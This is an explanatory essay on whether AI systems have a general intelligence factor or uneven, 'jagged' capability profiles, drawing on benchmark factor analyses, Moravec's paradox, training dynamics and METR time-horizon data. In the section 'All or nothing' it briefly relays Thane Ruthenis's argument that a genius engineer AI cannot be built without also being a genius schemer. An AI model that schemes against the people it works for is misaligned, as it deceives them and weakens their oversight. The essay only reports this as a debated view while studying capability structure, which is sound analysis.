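The entry argues that people tend to underestimate how much different tasks have in common. An ancient Greek would have seen little similarity between sailing a ship and forging iron, but someone who knows about the cerebellum can see that both involve controlling movements in real time and correcting errors. We still don't know how brains do much of what they do, so later discoveries should reveal more overlap, and the entry recommends allowing for that now.

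This advice is unsound because the surprises have gone both ways. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, gave several examples of unexpectedly narrow ability in his 2014 post *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*. AI researchers had thought in terms of general intelligence from the start, yet programs mastered chess, won the quiz show Jeopardy! and drove cars through traffic while being able to do little else. Language models then proved unexpectedly broad. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, an analysis from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes how models trained to predict the next word of fairly unfiltered web text overtook specialised programs on many language tasks.

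### All or nothing

In *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, Thane Ruthenis takes the argument about cars to its extreme, claiming that a mind either has a component that can build and use a model of anything or has no general intelligence at all. If that is right, nobody can build a genius engineer that isn't also a genius schemer.

Ruthenis offers two analogies. The first comes from computing, where a system that falls even slightly short of being able to run every program is a fundamentally weaker kind of machine. The second comes from probability theory, where a few simple requirements determine the rules for reasoning under uncertainty, which suggests that some abilities have only one correct form.

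The main argument starts from the fact that any mind is smaller than the world it lives in, so it has to summarise it. Each level of summary follows its own rules. A ball doesn't behave like its particles, and the rules of storytelling have little to do with grammar. An agent can't know which kind of object it will have to think about next, so Ruthenis concludes that it must be able to model any kind.

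At most, this shows that a fully capable agent needs an unrestricted ability to form models, not that it will use them all equally well. Ruthenis leaves room for large differences. A newly formed general component might have little computing power, run only occasionally and be overridden by instinct most of the time. Humans with modern brains hunted and gathered for thousands of years before they started a civilisation. So even if the component is all or nothing, the abilities it supports can be uneven.

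The same concession makes the view hard to test. A "weak" AGI would behave mostly like the specialised routines around its general component, so an observer could fail to recognise it as general. Ruthenis believes that language models have an enormous stock of prepared routines and no general component. A model told that "vulpnftj" equals −1 and asked for 3 + vulpnftj will answer 2, although it has almost certainly never seen that variable before. Ruthenis thinks it has only inserted the value into a routine it already had. Someone else could call this a small piece of learning, and the answer is consistent with both interpretations.

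### Is generality worth the cost?

Armstrong accepts that general intelligence is possible but doubts that it is a good way to become strong in many domains. He imagines three abilities, social, spatial and scientific, each scored from 0 to 100, and defines a machine's power as the product of its scores. Suppose three machines take equal effort to build. One scores (10, 10, 10), for a power of 1,000, another scores (20, 20, 5), for 2,000, and the third scores (100, 5, 5), for 2,500. The specialist is therefore the best choice, even though multiplying the scores penalises weaknesses.

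Combining specialists might not help. Armstrong supposes that putting (100, 5, 5) and (5, 100, 5) into one mind yields only (21, 21, 5), because the parts interfere. The combined mind's power would be 2,205, less than the 2,500 of either specialist alone.

A commenter objected that humans can train for hundreds of occupations, such as chemical engineering and programming, that evolution never produced a specialised species for. This would need explaining if the drawbacks of generality outweighed its benefits. Armstrong replied that a minimum of understanding and planning may achieve a lot, especially when each generation can build on the last. That is plausible, but it is also a reason to think that the benefits of a little generality far outweigh its drawbacks.

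The example proves only that such a world is conceivable, because Armstrong chose how much effort each combination of abilities takes. If (20, 20, 20) took the same effort as the others, its power would be 8,000 and the generalist would easily be the most powerful. To find out whether our world is like the example, we need to know what happens to a machine's other abilities when its developers improve one of them.

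### How to find a common factor

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and he proposed a single underlying quantity, now known as *g*, to explain it. In his data, pupils' scores in French and English had a correlation of 0.67, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. French scores had a correlation of 0.88 with *g*, which he inferred from all the tests. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation accounted for, so English accounted for about 45% of the variation in French scores and *g* for about 77%.

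Researchers now usually start with a table of scores, with one row for each person and one column for each test. They put the tests on a common scale by subtracting each test's average and dividing by its spread. They then find the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of the scores that accounts for as much of the total variation as possible. The second component accounts for as much as possible of what remains, and so on. Researchers also use a related method, factor analysis, to explain only the variation the tests share, treating the rest as specific to each test.

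If there are K tests and every pair has the same correlation r, the first component's share of the variation is

(1 + (K − 1)r) ÷ K

Five tests with correlations of 0.5 give (1 + 2) ÷ 5 = 60%, while twenty-seven tests with the same correlations give only 52%. Even five unrelated tests give 20%, because there are so few of them. A high percentage is therefore less impressive when it comes from only a handful of tests.

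*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that the first component typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in human data. David Krakauer, one of the three researchers Kilov was answering, distinguishes *g* as this statistical regularity, which is well established, from *g* as a single mental capacity that causes it, which remains a theory.

Neither idea explains what separates humans from chimpanzees, because both concern differences among people. Arbital's entry gives the analogy of someone trying to invent the aeroplane, who would want to know how birds stay in the air at all and would learn little from a factor that predicted which pigeons turn faster. Krakauer also mentions evidence for a common factor in mice, which cannot learn algebra. So a species can have a common factor without general intelligence in the sense that matters here.

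### What the studies of language models found

To apply the method to AI, researchers treat models as the people and benchmarks as the tests. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) found three factors in models from the GPT-3 period, which it identified as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (the basic skill of predicting text). *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) found one general factor in a much larger sample, plus a smaller factor that combined knowledge with reading and writing.

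Ruan and colleagues (2024) helped develop "observational scaling laws", which researchers fit to existing models instead of training new ones. Researchers who take this approach assume that a model's many benchmark scores are weighted sums of a few underlying capabilities. Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption on a public leaderboard of open models in *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning*. In 2026, Krakauer analysed major releases from 2019 to 2025. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reported a factor analysis of 156 widely used models.

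| Study | Models | Tests | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | three factors: 33%, 31% and 17% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | general factor: 66% |
| Jin and colleagues | 4,576 | 6 | first three components: 76%, 15% and 6% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | first component: 90% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 | 10 | one factor: 75% |

The 2023 analysis by Burnell and colleagues can be reconciled with the others, even though they concluded that the abilities of language models are "not monolithic". Their three factors are positively correlated, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.51. The average correlation between their 27 tasks was 0.56, so by the formula above, a single component would account for at least 57% of the variation in the same data. One general factor and three related ones can both be fair descriptions of the same scores.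 The three-factor model fitted the data rather poorly, which is unsurprising with almost as many tasks as models, but a second method grouped most of the tasks similarly.

*From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (2026) also fits three factors, using answers to individual questions from six benchmarks. The researchers named one "procedural commonsense" and another "misconception resistance". The second depends mostly on a single benchmark, TruthfulQA, so it may partly reflect the style of that benchmark's questions. The researchers chose three factors because the results were stable and easy to interpret. They also used varimax rotation, which spreads the variation across factors so that each question depends mainly on one. This makes the factors easier to name, but it tends to break up a general factor if there is one.

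The leaderboard that Jin and colleagues used has a different problem. Thousands of its models are modified versions of a few base models, so the 4,576 models are far from independent. When they analysed the descendants of eight popular base models separately, five groups had nearly the same pattern of components, but the other three did not. The structure of ability therefore depends partly on which family of models we examine.

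Across all these studies, models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Epoch AI also compared how 17 benchmarks rank models, and the median correlation between rankings was 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different ones. Overlap in subject matter is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the correlation between categories should then be much lower.

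### Why scores rise together

These percentages are higher than the usual 40% to 60% for people, but that doesn't mean machines are more general than we are. If a psychologist tested a mixed group of five-year-olds and adults, vocabulary, arithmetic skill and shoe size would be strongly correlated, because all three are greater in adults. Samples of models similarly mix old and new ones. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks covering many years will show higher correlations, since models released years apart differ in performance on almost any task.

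Krakauer tried to remove the effect of shared progress over time. For each benchmark, he fitted a straight line to scores by release date and kept only the amount by which each model's score was above or below the line. The average correlation among his five tests was then 0.71, and the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%. So shared progress accounts for some of the general factor, but most of it remains.

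Krakauer also argues that the general factor has weakened since it peaked. In a set of four tests, the first component explained 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among those from the next six months, and 64% among later ones. He attributes the fall to specialisation, as developers turned to reasoning models, tools and extra training for code. But the three groups contain only eight, seven and four models, and he accepts that the data can't confirm a second factor in the last group. The fall may also have occurred because most models now get nearly full marks on some tests. The small remaining differences between their scores are then largely noise, which weakens the correlations between tests.

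Krakauer's evidence for trade-offs is weaker still, because his method would produce negative correlations even if there were no trade-offs. After he subtracted the general factor, seven of the ten correlations between tests were negative, with an average of −0.24, and he concludes that models gain in one area at the expense of another. But if we subtract a student's average mark from each of her five marks, the remainders must add up to zero, so some will be negative whenever others are positive. For five equally weighted tests with equally variable remainders, the average correlation has to be −0.25, which is almost exactly what he found.

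Computing power is another shared cause. A model trained with more of it usually gets better at many things. Burnell and colleagues found that larger models scored higher on all three of their factors, and Ilić and Gignac found a similar relation for their general factor, with diminishing returns. Jin and colleagues report that the computing power used in the first and largest stage of training predicts scores on general reasoning tests fairly well, and that later training adds much less.

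Models also learn from overlapping collections of internet text, and companies train them with the popular benchmarks in mind. A company may work on ten benchmarks at once, and its model will then score well on all of them even if the abilities they test have nothing in common.

The benchmarks may overlap too. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* treats its single factor as evidence for a general capability but also as a criticism of the tests, since ten benchmarks that measure much the same thing are a poor survey of the mind. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 how overlap can produce a general factor without any general ability. If there are 100 small, unrelated skills and each test uses 60 of them at random, any two tests will share 36 skills on average, which gives a correlation of about 36 ÷ 60 = 0.6. A factor analysis would then find a strong common factor, although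 none of the 100 skills is general.

### Deep and contingent explanations

Epoch AI reduces the possible explanations to two hypothetical worlds. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, and developers can only raise or lower that ability. In the "contingent" world, models have many independent abilities. Developers have to work on each one separately, and they work on all of them because customers want models that can do everything. Benchmark scores would look roughly the same in both worlds.

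Epoch AI's own data give a slight hint. The first component accounted for about half the variation in its collection of benchmark scores, and every test contributed to it positively. A second component, of borderline statistical significance, went with good performance on long computer tasks and poor performance on vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude, so Epoch AI called it "Claudiness". OpenAI's models, including GPT-5, were at the other end. Anthropic had concentrated on coding and on models that carry out tasks by themselves, and this work didn't make Claude exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI counts this as a bit of evidence for the contingent world. (Its researchers had to estimate many missing scores from similar models, which is another reason for caution.)

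Better evidence would come from improving one ability on purpose and checking whether the others change. Jin and colleagues did this by giving several models extra training on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions. Here are the results for two of the models, as percentages.

| Model | Following instructions | Competition mathematics | Graduate-level science | Professional knowledge and reasoning |
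|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, before | 12 | 5 | 33 | 33 |
| Llama-3-8B, after | 50 | 5 | 32 | 33 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, before | 36 | 29 | 40 | 53 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, after | 55 | 32 | 36 | 52 |

Both models became much better at following instructions, while their other scores changed by a few points at most. Some of the improvement may be specific to IFEval, since the models trained on that test. Still, one score rose almost alone, even though scores across 4,576 models show a strong general factor.

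The 2023 figures from Burnell and colleagues also suggest that some training improves one ability while harming another. Models with extra training to follow instructions tended to score higher on the reasoning factor and lower on the language-modelling factor, though this is only a correlation.

Whether a machine's abilities rise together may therefore depend on the stage of training. The first stage, on huge amounts of text, seems to raise many abilities together, while later training can raise only a few. If so, how closely abilities rise together depends on where developers direct their effort, and a general factor measured across past models won't necessarily hold for a model trained differently.

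As another test, Epoch AI suggests finding a benchmark for something unusual that no model has practised and checking whether scores on it follow the general factor. But outsiders don't know what the models saw in training, so they can't tell what would be unusual for a model. Tests that the best models do badly on also attract more attention than others, which would distort the results.

### A common factor with uneven profiles

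Even a perfect common factor wouldn't make any machine resemble a human. Three invented models illustrate this, scored on a scale where the human reference is 100 in every domain.

| | Mathematics | Social judgement | Spatial reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reference | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Model 1 | 120 | 10 | 40 |
| Model 2 | 160 | 20 | 50 |
| Model 3 | 200 | 30 | 60 |

Each of the three models scores higher than the one before it, by 40 points in mathematics and by 10 in every other domain. Every pair of abilities therefore has a correlation of exactly 1, and one component accounts for all of the variation. Yet all three models are far better than people at mathematics and far worse at social judgement, and the gap between a model's best and worst scores grows from 110 points in the first model to 170 in the third.

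The method can't detect this unevenness because its first step removes it. That step subtracts each test's average and divides by its spread, which turns the three scores in every column into −1, 0 and 1. This discards the averages, which were 160 in mathematics and 20 in social judgement, and the calculation doesn't use the human scores.

The method also cannot detect a weakness that all models share equally, just as it cannot detect an ability that all healthy adults have to the same degree. If every model in a sample scored zero for long-term memory storage, as GPT-4 and GPT-5 did, a researcher would have to drop the memory test, and the general factor would look just as strong without it.

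Conversely, models can have humanlike profiles even when their abilities don't rise together. Suppose three other models score (101, 100, 99), (99, 101, 100) and (100, 99, 101). Each is within a point of the human reference in every domain, so its profile is nearly identical to the human one. But every pair of abilities has a correlation of −0.5, so there is no positive common factor.

This limits how much the statistics can help settle the dispute about a single scale. Chilson and Schwitzgebel objected that different plausible weights give different rankings. But when abilities rise together as closely as they do in the first three models, any positive weights rank Model 3 above Model 2 and Model 2 above Model 1. For the same reason, an index such as Epoch AI's, which combines 39 benchmarks into one number, is a reasonable way to compare models with each other.

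Even if abilities correlate perfectly across models, a comparison between a model and a person still depends on how the domains are weighted. Model 3 averages about 97 with equal weights, but 107 if mathematics counts for 40% and the other two domains for 30% each.

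## Why machine profiles differ from human ones, and whether the gaps are closing

To explain why a machine like Model 3 in the last example would be twice as good as people at mathematics and far worse at social judgement, we have to look at how each kind of mind developed. Correlations between test scores can't explain it. Evolution shaped human brains for survival, while companies train language models on human writing and on problems whose answers a computer can check. Other pressures make machines more like us. In tests, some gaps are closing quickly, while others have hardly changed.

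### Moravec's paradox

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could fairly easily match adults at draughts or intelligence tests, but he thought it "difficult or impossible" to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. He attributed this difference to evolution. The brain encodes about a billion years of experience in seeing and moving, so we do these things superbly and hardly notice the effort. Abstract thought may be less than 100,000 years old, and it seems harder than it is because we are still bad at it.

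*Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), by the robotics company Physical Intelligence, gives a modern example. Language models can solve International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal level but can't write down the answer with a pencil.

*Moravec's Paradox Comes From The Availability Heuristic* explains that people now use Moravec's name for two claims. The original claim was that perception and movement take enormous amounts of computation. The much broader popular version is that whatever is hard for people is easy for computers, and vice versa.

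The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan disputes the popular version in AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (January 2026). He argues that nobody has ever tested it, and that it seems true because AI researchers ignore most tasks. Suppose someone sorts 400 tasks by whether they are easy or hard for people and for machines, and finds 100 in each of the four groups. Knowing that a task is easy for people wouldn't help her predict whether it is easy for machines. But she might discard the tasks that are easy for both, such as judging how bright an image is, because they are boring. If she also discards those that are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices, every remaining task will fit the paradox. Narayanan doesn't count real tasks either, so his objection shows that the popular version is untested, not that it is false.

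He also doubts the evolutionary explanation. Moravec admired the reasoning programs of the 1970s, which could work out how to stack blocks, but such programs succeed only in narrow worlds with completely specified rules. Reasoning about law or medicine takes common sense, which is supposedly hard for machines. Abstract reasoning may not be a separate skill that a machine can have without the older abilities it depends on.

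Computer vision is his best counterexample. People cited it as proof of the paradox until about 2012, when machines became dramatically better at recognising objects. The main scientific ideas dated from the 1980s, but researchers had only recently begun to run them on graphics processors. The example is evidence against using the paradox to forecast progress, but it fits Moravec's original claim fairly well, because what had been missing was largely computing power.

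So how long ago a human skill evolved is a poor guide to when machines will acquire it, though it better indicates where people set a high standard without realising it. Strong natural selection improved our balance and eyesight over a long time, but there has been little time or selective pressure to improve our algebra. A machine equally able at algebra and balance would therefore seem brilliant at algebra and clumsy on its feet by human standards.

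### Tokens, checkable answers and fixed weights

Some differences come from the form in which a machine receives information. Software cuts text into tokens, which are common words or parts of words, and gives the language model a number for each. If "strawberry" arrives as "str", "aw" and "berry", the model gets three numbers, which don't show how many *r*s the word contains. It has to learn the spelling of each piece separately. Similarly, people who can say "strawberry" may have to stop and think to count how often their lips close as they say it. Early chatbots were notorious for miscounting the *r*s. A model can avoid the problem by first writing the word out letter by letter, so the miscounting is poor evidence of how well it reasons.

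Other differences come from what training rewards. In reinforcement learning with checkable answers, a model makes many attempts at a problem, a program checks each one, and training makes successful approaches more likely. This suits mathematics problems with known answers and code that has to pass tests, but it suits legal argument much less because, as Narayanan points out, no program can give immediate and accurate feedback on millions of arguments.

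Whether a program can check the answer may matter more than the distinction he draws between closed domains, such as chess, and open ones, such as scientific research. Research mathematics is far more open-ended than chess, yet AI has progressed rapidly there. Genewein and colleagues mention an AI system that produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in one batch, many with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

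Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) conjecture in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* that this kind of training may make profiles more uneven by pushing models towards specific goals, while more of the initial training on text may even them out. This fits the evidence that the first stage of training raises many abilities together and that later training can raise only a few. Genewein and colleagues report that over the past year the later stages have begun to use as much computing power as the first, or more. If the conjecture is right, developers now devote a larger share of their computing power to the training that makes profiles more uneven.

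Shu and Wei (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation*, try to turn this idea into a mathematical theory. Training changes a model in many small steps, and they define an ability's share of a step as

effect of the step on that ability ÷ total effect on all abilities

They argue that if training keeps improving mainly a few abilities, the profile must become uneven. Training one ability can also help another that relies on the same internal features, or harm one that conflicts with it.

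A bigger share is by definition a bigger immediate change, so the theory comes close to saying only that abilities that improve more end up having improved more. Its main theorem, that uneven shares over a whole training run guarantee uneven gains, also seems to be wrong. Suppose the first phase of training has 1 unit of updates, worth 3 points per unit, and ability A gets 75% of them and ability B the rest. The second phase has 3 units, worth 1 point per unit, and A gets 25%. A has then received 1.5 units and B 2.5, but both have gained 3 points.

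The theory is more useful for its predictions. Shu and Wei expect that a bigger model trained on the same narrow goal will still have uneven abilities, and that training aimed directly at a neglected ability will restore it. Both predictions can be tested, but Shu and Wei report no experiments.

Another cause is that most models stop learning once training ends. Their weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed, so a model keeps a new fact only while it is in the context window or in a file the model can consult. Developers can't simply keep training a model on each day's work, because new training may overwrite old skills, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. People keep learning as they work. This difference most directly affects long-term memory and any job that people learn by doing.

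*Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) instead presumes that much of the unevenness in machine profiles comes from gaps in metacognition (the ability to monitor one's own thinking), mental flexibility, common sense and the updating of knowledge. It describes a chess endgame in which Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had tools and feedback but apparently lacked metacognition. Humans can often use one strength to make up for a weakness, as when a student who gets a D in the middle of term notices the problem and works harder. This explanation is compatible with those based on training, because it leaves open why training failed to produce these abilities.

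### An experiment with known answers

These explanations are hard to test on a large language model because nobody knows exactly what it needs to compute. Tsiokos (2026), in *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, avoided this problem by using a game simple enough that the right answer to every input is known.

In each round, a small neural network receives four weights and the slot, from one to five, that each weight goes into. The lower layer of the task is to add up the weights in each slot. The upper layer uses only the total in slot 1, which is low if it is at most 1, high if it is at least 2, and neutral in between. A high total turns a hidden switch on, a low total turns it off, and a neutral total leaves it unchanged. When the switch is off, the next round's slot 1 total has a 50% chance of being low, 25% of being neutral and 25% of being high. When it is on, the chances of low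 and high are swapped. The network has to predict these chances, so it must add up the weights in slot 1 and keep track of whether the switch is on.

Tsiokos trained networks only on the prediction, then examined what they had learned about the totals. A probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal activity, could recover the slot 1 total on 97–98% of new boards, compared with 26–37% before training. For the other four slots, which the prediction never uses, the figure fell from 24–37% to 5–10%. A more flexible probe still recovered about 38% of those totals, so the networks hadn't erased them. In a version of the game where all five slots mattered, all five totals became readable.

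The networks also had a low average prediction error, less than a thirtieth of the limit Tsiokos had set. But on specially constructed sequences of boards, their worst predictions assigned about 25 percentage points of probability to the wrong outcomes. That is the full difference in probability between the two switch positions, so in those cases the network was in effect predicting as if the switch were in the wrong position.

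Errors about the current board were just as concentrated. Three later networks misread 473 boards between them, and 433 of those were close to the boundaries between low, neutral and high. Only 930 of the 24,435 possible boards are that close to a boundary.

Tsiokos then changed how the totals reached the prediction.

| Condition | Boards misread in each of three runs |
|---|---|
| Network learns the totals but doesn't use them as an input to the prediction | 331, 725, 637 |
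| Network learns the totals and feeds them into the prediction | 117, 43, 39 |
| Network receives the exact totals as numbers on a scale | 317, 121, 10 |
| Network receives the exact totals, with a separate input for each possible value | 0, 0, 2 |

The last two rows contain the same information in different forms, much as tokens and letters do. Other runs showed how easily a network can lose a skill. Tsiokos took three networks that added up the weights correctly in all 1,555 test cases and trained them further on the prediction alone. After one update, they were right in only 393, 5 and 518 cases. When he stopped the prediction's training signal from reaching the part that did the adding, all 1,555 answers stayed correct.

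These results show that a network can be uneven even when the rules are simple and its training covers them, and that the form of the input and later training can contribute. They don't show how much of the unevenness in large models has these causes. The networks had about 40,000 parameters, each condition had three runs, and all the games belonged to one family. Tsiokos examined 42 sequences with large errors and couldn't explain 19. Even networks that received the exact totals sometimes failed his tests. He says the findings still need to be tested in larger systems.

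### What makes machines more like people

Language models learn from human writing, so they pick up human concepts as well as facts. Genewein and colleagues discuss the possibility that this also limits the models. They think a model trained on as much text as today's models, but only on science from before Newton, would be highly unlikely to arrive at general relativity. If they are right, models may also miss what the people who wrote their training text missed.

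But the text comes from millions of people. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) notes that large language models hold vastly more factual knowledge than any individual. Writing also leaves out much of what everyone can do, such as keeping their balance on a bus. A model that learned perfectly from all human writing would therefore have a profile unlike any single writer's.

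A machine also may not organise its knowledge as we do. Genewein and colleagues cite an argument by N. Lawrence that people form compact ideas partly because they take in and give out information slowly. A machine that can read several books in seconds has less need to summarise, so it may form different concepts or less general ones.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes a bolder case for resemblance. It argues that as networks get better at more tasks, they come to represent the world in similar ways, because they are all modelling the same world and few representations suit many tasks at once. The researchers tested this with captioned pictures, measuring the overlap between the pictures a vision model treats as most alike and the captions a language model treats as most alike. Better language models overlapped more with vision models, even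 though one kind had learned from words and the other from images. The best score was only about 0.16 out of 1, and the paper leaves open whether that counts as strong agreement.

Later work supports a weaker version of the hypothesis. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed that larger networks can get higher similarity scores for purely statistical reasons. After they corrected for this, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared, but networks still tended to represent the same items as close neighbours.

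Even if two systems had identical internal representations, they might not have similar abilities, because one might use the information better than the other. Tsiokos's probe could read the slot 1 total almost perfectly in networks that still made bad predictions.

Commercial demand may do more than a shared world to make machine and human profiles alike. Companies want systems that do human jobs, and one weakness can prevent a sale. In *The Shape of AI*, published on One Useful Thing, Ethan Mollick argues that a system is only as functional as its worst components. For example, he says models can't yet replace doctors because they aren't good enough at reading medical images. Developers therefore have a strong reason to raise a model's weak abilities towards the human level, but hardly any reason to reduce its strong ones, such as mathematics.

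Companies can also work around a weakness by combining models. Mathur, Boscoboinik and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity*, asked 30 versions of language models 155 open-ended scientific questions and counted how many distinct, coherent ideas each produced. The strongest models were good at different subjects, and groups of models produced more ideas than any single model. A laboratory that can use several models has less reason to wait for one that has no weak subjects.

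Mathur and colleagues also found that the number of ideas varied more from question to question in stronger models, which they interpret as growing unevenness. This may be partly an effect of the measurement scale. If a model goes from 2 ideas on one question and 10 on another to 6 and 30, its range triples but its relative strengths stay the same. The study used models from 2025 and earlier.

### ARC-AGI-3 and time horizons

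The fastest recent change was on ARC-AGI-3, which tests how efficiently a player solves unfamiliar environments. People can solve all of them. ARC Prize published the following best scores for AI systems, using software as similar as possible for every model.

| Date (2026) | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

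(With a harness that used features designed by OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the same day.)

In March these results suggested that machines could barely explore an unfamiliar world. Six months later, the best model had closed well over half the gap with the human standard. So a very low score doesn't show that a gap will last, even on a test designed to require new learning. The scores don't show whether progress on these puzzles carries over to unfamiliar situations at work.

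METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses a measure that works across different kinds of task. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, then estimates how a model's chance of success falls on tasks that take people longer. The model's 50% time horizon is the length, in human working time, of a task it has an even chance of completing. A model with a one-hour horizon may finish such a task in two minutes, because the hour measures the task's difficulty by the time a skilled person needs.

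*Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) reports a horizon of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 on METR's main set of tasks, nearly all of which are in software and research. METR later corrected its method, which lowered some recent values by up to 20%. For an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR could say only that the horizon was at least 16 hours. It considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so it can no longer measure the best models well in the domain where it has the most data.

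In July 2025, METR compared domains in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*

| Domain | 50% time horizon | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics and science questions | about 50 to 200 minutes or more | doubling every 2 to 6 months |
| Using a computer by looking at the screen | 40 to 100 times shorter | similar |
| Self-driving (Tesla) | not directly comparable | about 0.6 doublings a year |

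METR warned that the data for many of these domains were less reliable than for its main tasks and that individual results were noisy. It had to estimate some horizons from overall benchmark scores, without detailed results for each task.

A weak ability can improve quickly without catching up. The horizon for computer use is 40 to 100 times shorter than the one for software, a gap of between five and seven doublings. If both horizons double every four months, computer use will stay about two years behind. The gap in driving would grow, because the driving horizon doubles about 0.6 times a year. In two years it would become 2.3 times longer, while a horizon that doubled every four months would become 64 times longer.

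Those rates may not have lasted. OSWorld, one of the benchmarks METR used to measure computer use, consists mostly of short desktop tasks. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4 completed 75% of the tasks in an updated version, slightly more than the 72% it reported for people. The average gap seems to have closed on short desktop tasks like these.

### Memory, long projects and physical work

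AI does worse on longer jobs. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view about how AI capabilities could overtake* (2026) cites findings that AI fails at more than 95% of remote freelance projects. A model can fail this often even if it gets most steps right. If a project has 30 steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time, independently of the others, it will complete the project about 4% of the time. At 99% per step, it would complete the project about 74% of the time. People make mistakes at individual steps too, but they often notice and correct them. A small improvement in a model's accuracy, or in its ability to notice errors, could therefore produce a sudden rise in completed projects.

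Lasting memory has improved less clearly. Hendrycks and colleagues gave both GPT-4 and GPT-5 a score of zero for it, and after the release of GPT-5.2, Mollick still described memory as a weak spot with very little improvement. Genewein and colleagues say that a human-level AGI would need continual learning, the ability to learn from each new experience without losing old skills, and that current methods don't yet supply it. Many researchers are working on continual learning, and larger context windows and better search may make it matter less. But nobody has shown that looking things up can fully replace getting better at a job through practice.

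Evidence about physical work is thin and mixed. Narayanan says that self-driving cars are already much safer than human drivers. That is a superhuman result in one physical skill, but it came after Waymo, the company he discusses, had tested its cars on public roads for more than 15 years. Cars also have wheels and run on roads built for them, while a robot that washes dishes in strangers' kitchens needs hands and has to cope with much more variety. Narayanan warns against assuming that such a robot must be far off, since a breakthrough could come as suddenly as it did in computer vision.

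### Closing the gaps without becoming human-like

People who say that the gaps are closing may mean that machines will reach the human level at everything, or that their profiles will become like ours. The first could happen without the second. Suppose people score 100 in both mathematics and remembering past work, while a model scores 300 in mathematics and 20 in memory. If the model later scores 3,000 and 120, it beats people at both, but its profile is less like ours than before, because its mathematics score has gone from 15 times its memory score to 25 times.

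Results on ARC-AGI-3 and OSWorld show that some large gaps can close, or nearly close, within months or a few years. Both tests have clear goals and automatic scoring, the conditions under which training works best. They are weak evidence about skills that take months to show results, such as bringing up a child or running a school, so the evidence does not show that every gap will eventually close.

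The claim that machine profiles will become human-like has the least support. For that to happen, machines would have to stop improving at what they do best while their weaknesses catch up. Progress can stop on tasks with a natural limit, such as counting the letters in a word, which both people and machines can do perfectly. It is unlikely to stop in mathematics or programming, where developers have strong reasons to keep improving their systems. Genewein and colleagues expect even the first AGI at the median human level to be superhuman at many tasks.

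The record best supports the claim that machine profiles will stay uneven as overall ability rises. In METR's comparison, the time horizons for software and computer use grew at similar rates from very different starting points, while the one for self-driving grew more slowly. Developers also keep improving machines' strengths along with their weaknesses. Toner argues in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* that AI capabilities will remain extremely uneven. However, the record is short, and METR's comparison is more than a year old.

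One set of figures seems to point the other way. Morris and colleagues propose a jaggedness index that starts by putting each of a model's scores on a human scale:

(model's score − human average) ÷ spread of human scores

The index is the standard deviation of the results, so a model that is equally far above or below people at everything gets zero. The paper illustrates it with two Gemini models on a mathematics competition and a set of ARC puzzles. The last row here adds a hypothetical model with full marks on both tests.

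| Model | Mathematics | Visual reasoning | Average | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |
| Full marks | 2.50 | 1.57 | 2.04 | 0.47 |

The newer model is better and more even. But any model that approaches full marks on both tests will get an index close to 0.47, even if it is much better at mathematics than vision, because the tests can't measure the difference. The index also caps every result at three times the human spread, so a model slightly above the cap in one domain and far above it in another would look perfectly even. Morris and colleagues take the fall in the index as a sign that Gemini's abilities are becoming smoother, though they call the two-test comparison simplified.

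### Is unevenness an artefact of the human yardstick?

Genewein and colleagues' report leaves open whether the jaggedness of AI is a fundamental theoretical property or an artefact of comparing machines with people. The answer depends on what we mean by jaggedness.

If "jagged" means unlike a human, the definition makes people the standard. Morris and colleagues call jaggedness an "inherently anthropocentric concept" and point out that no one is equally good at everything, and that even the average of a large group has strengths and weaknesses. A model with the same strengths and weaknesses as people would count as smooth on their index. An index that used a machine's profile as the standard could rate people as jagged.

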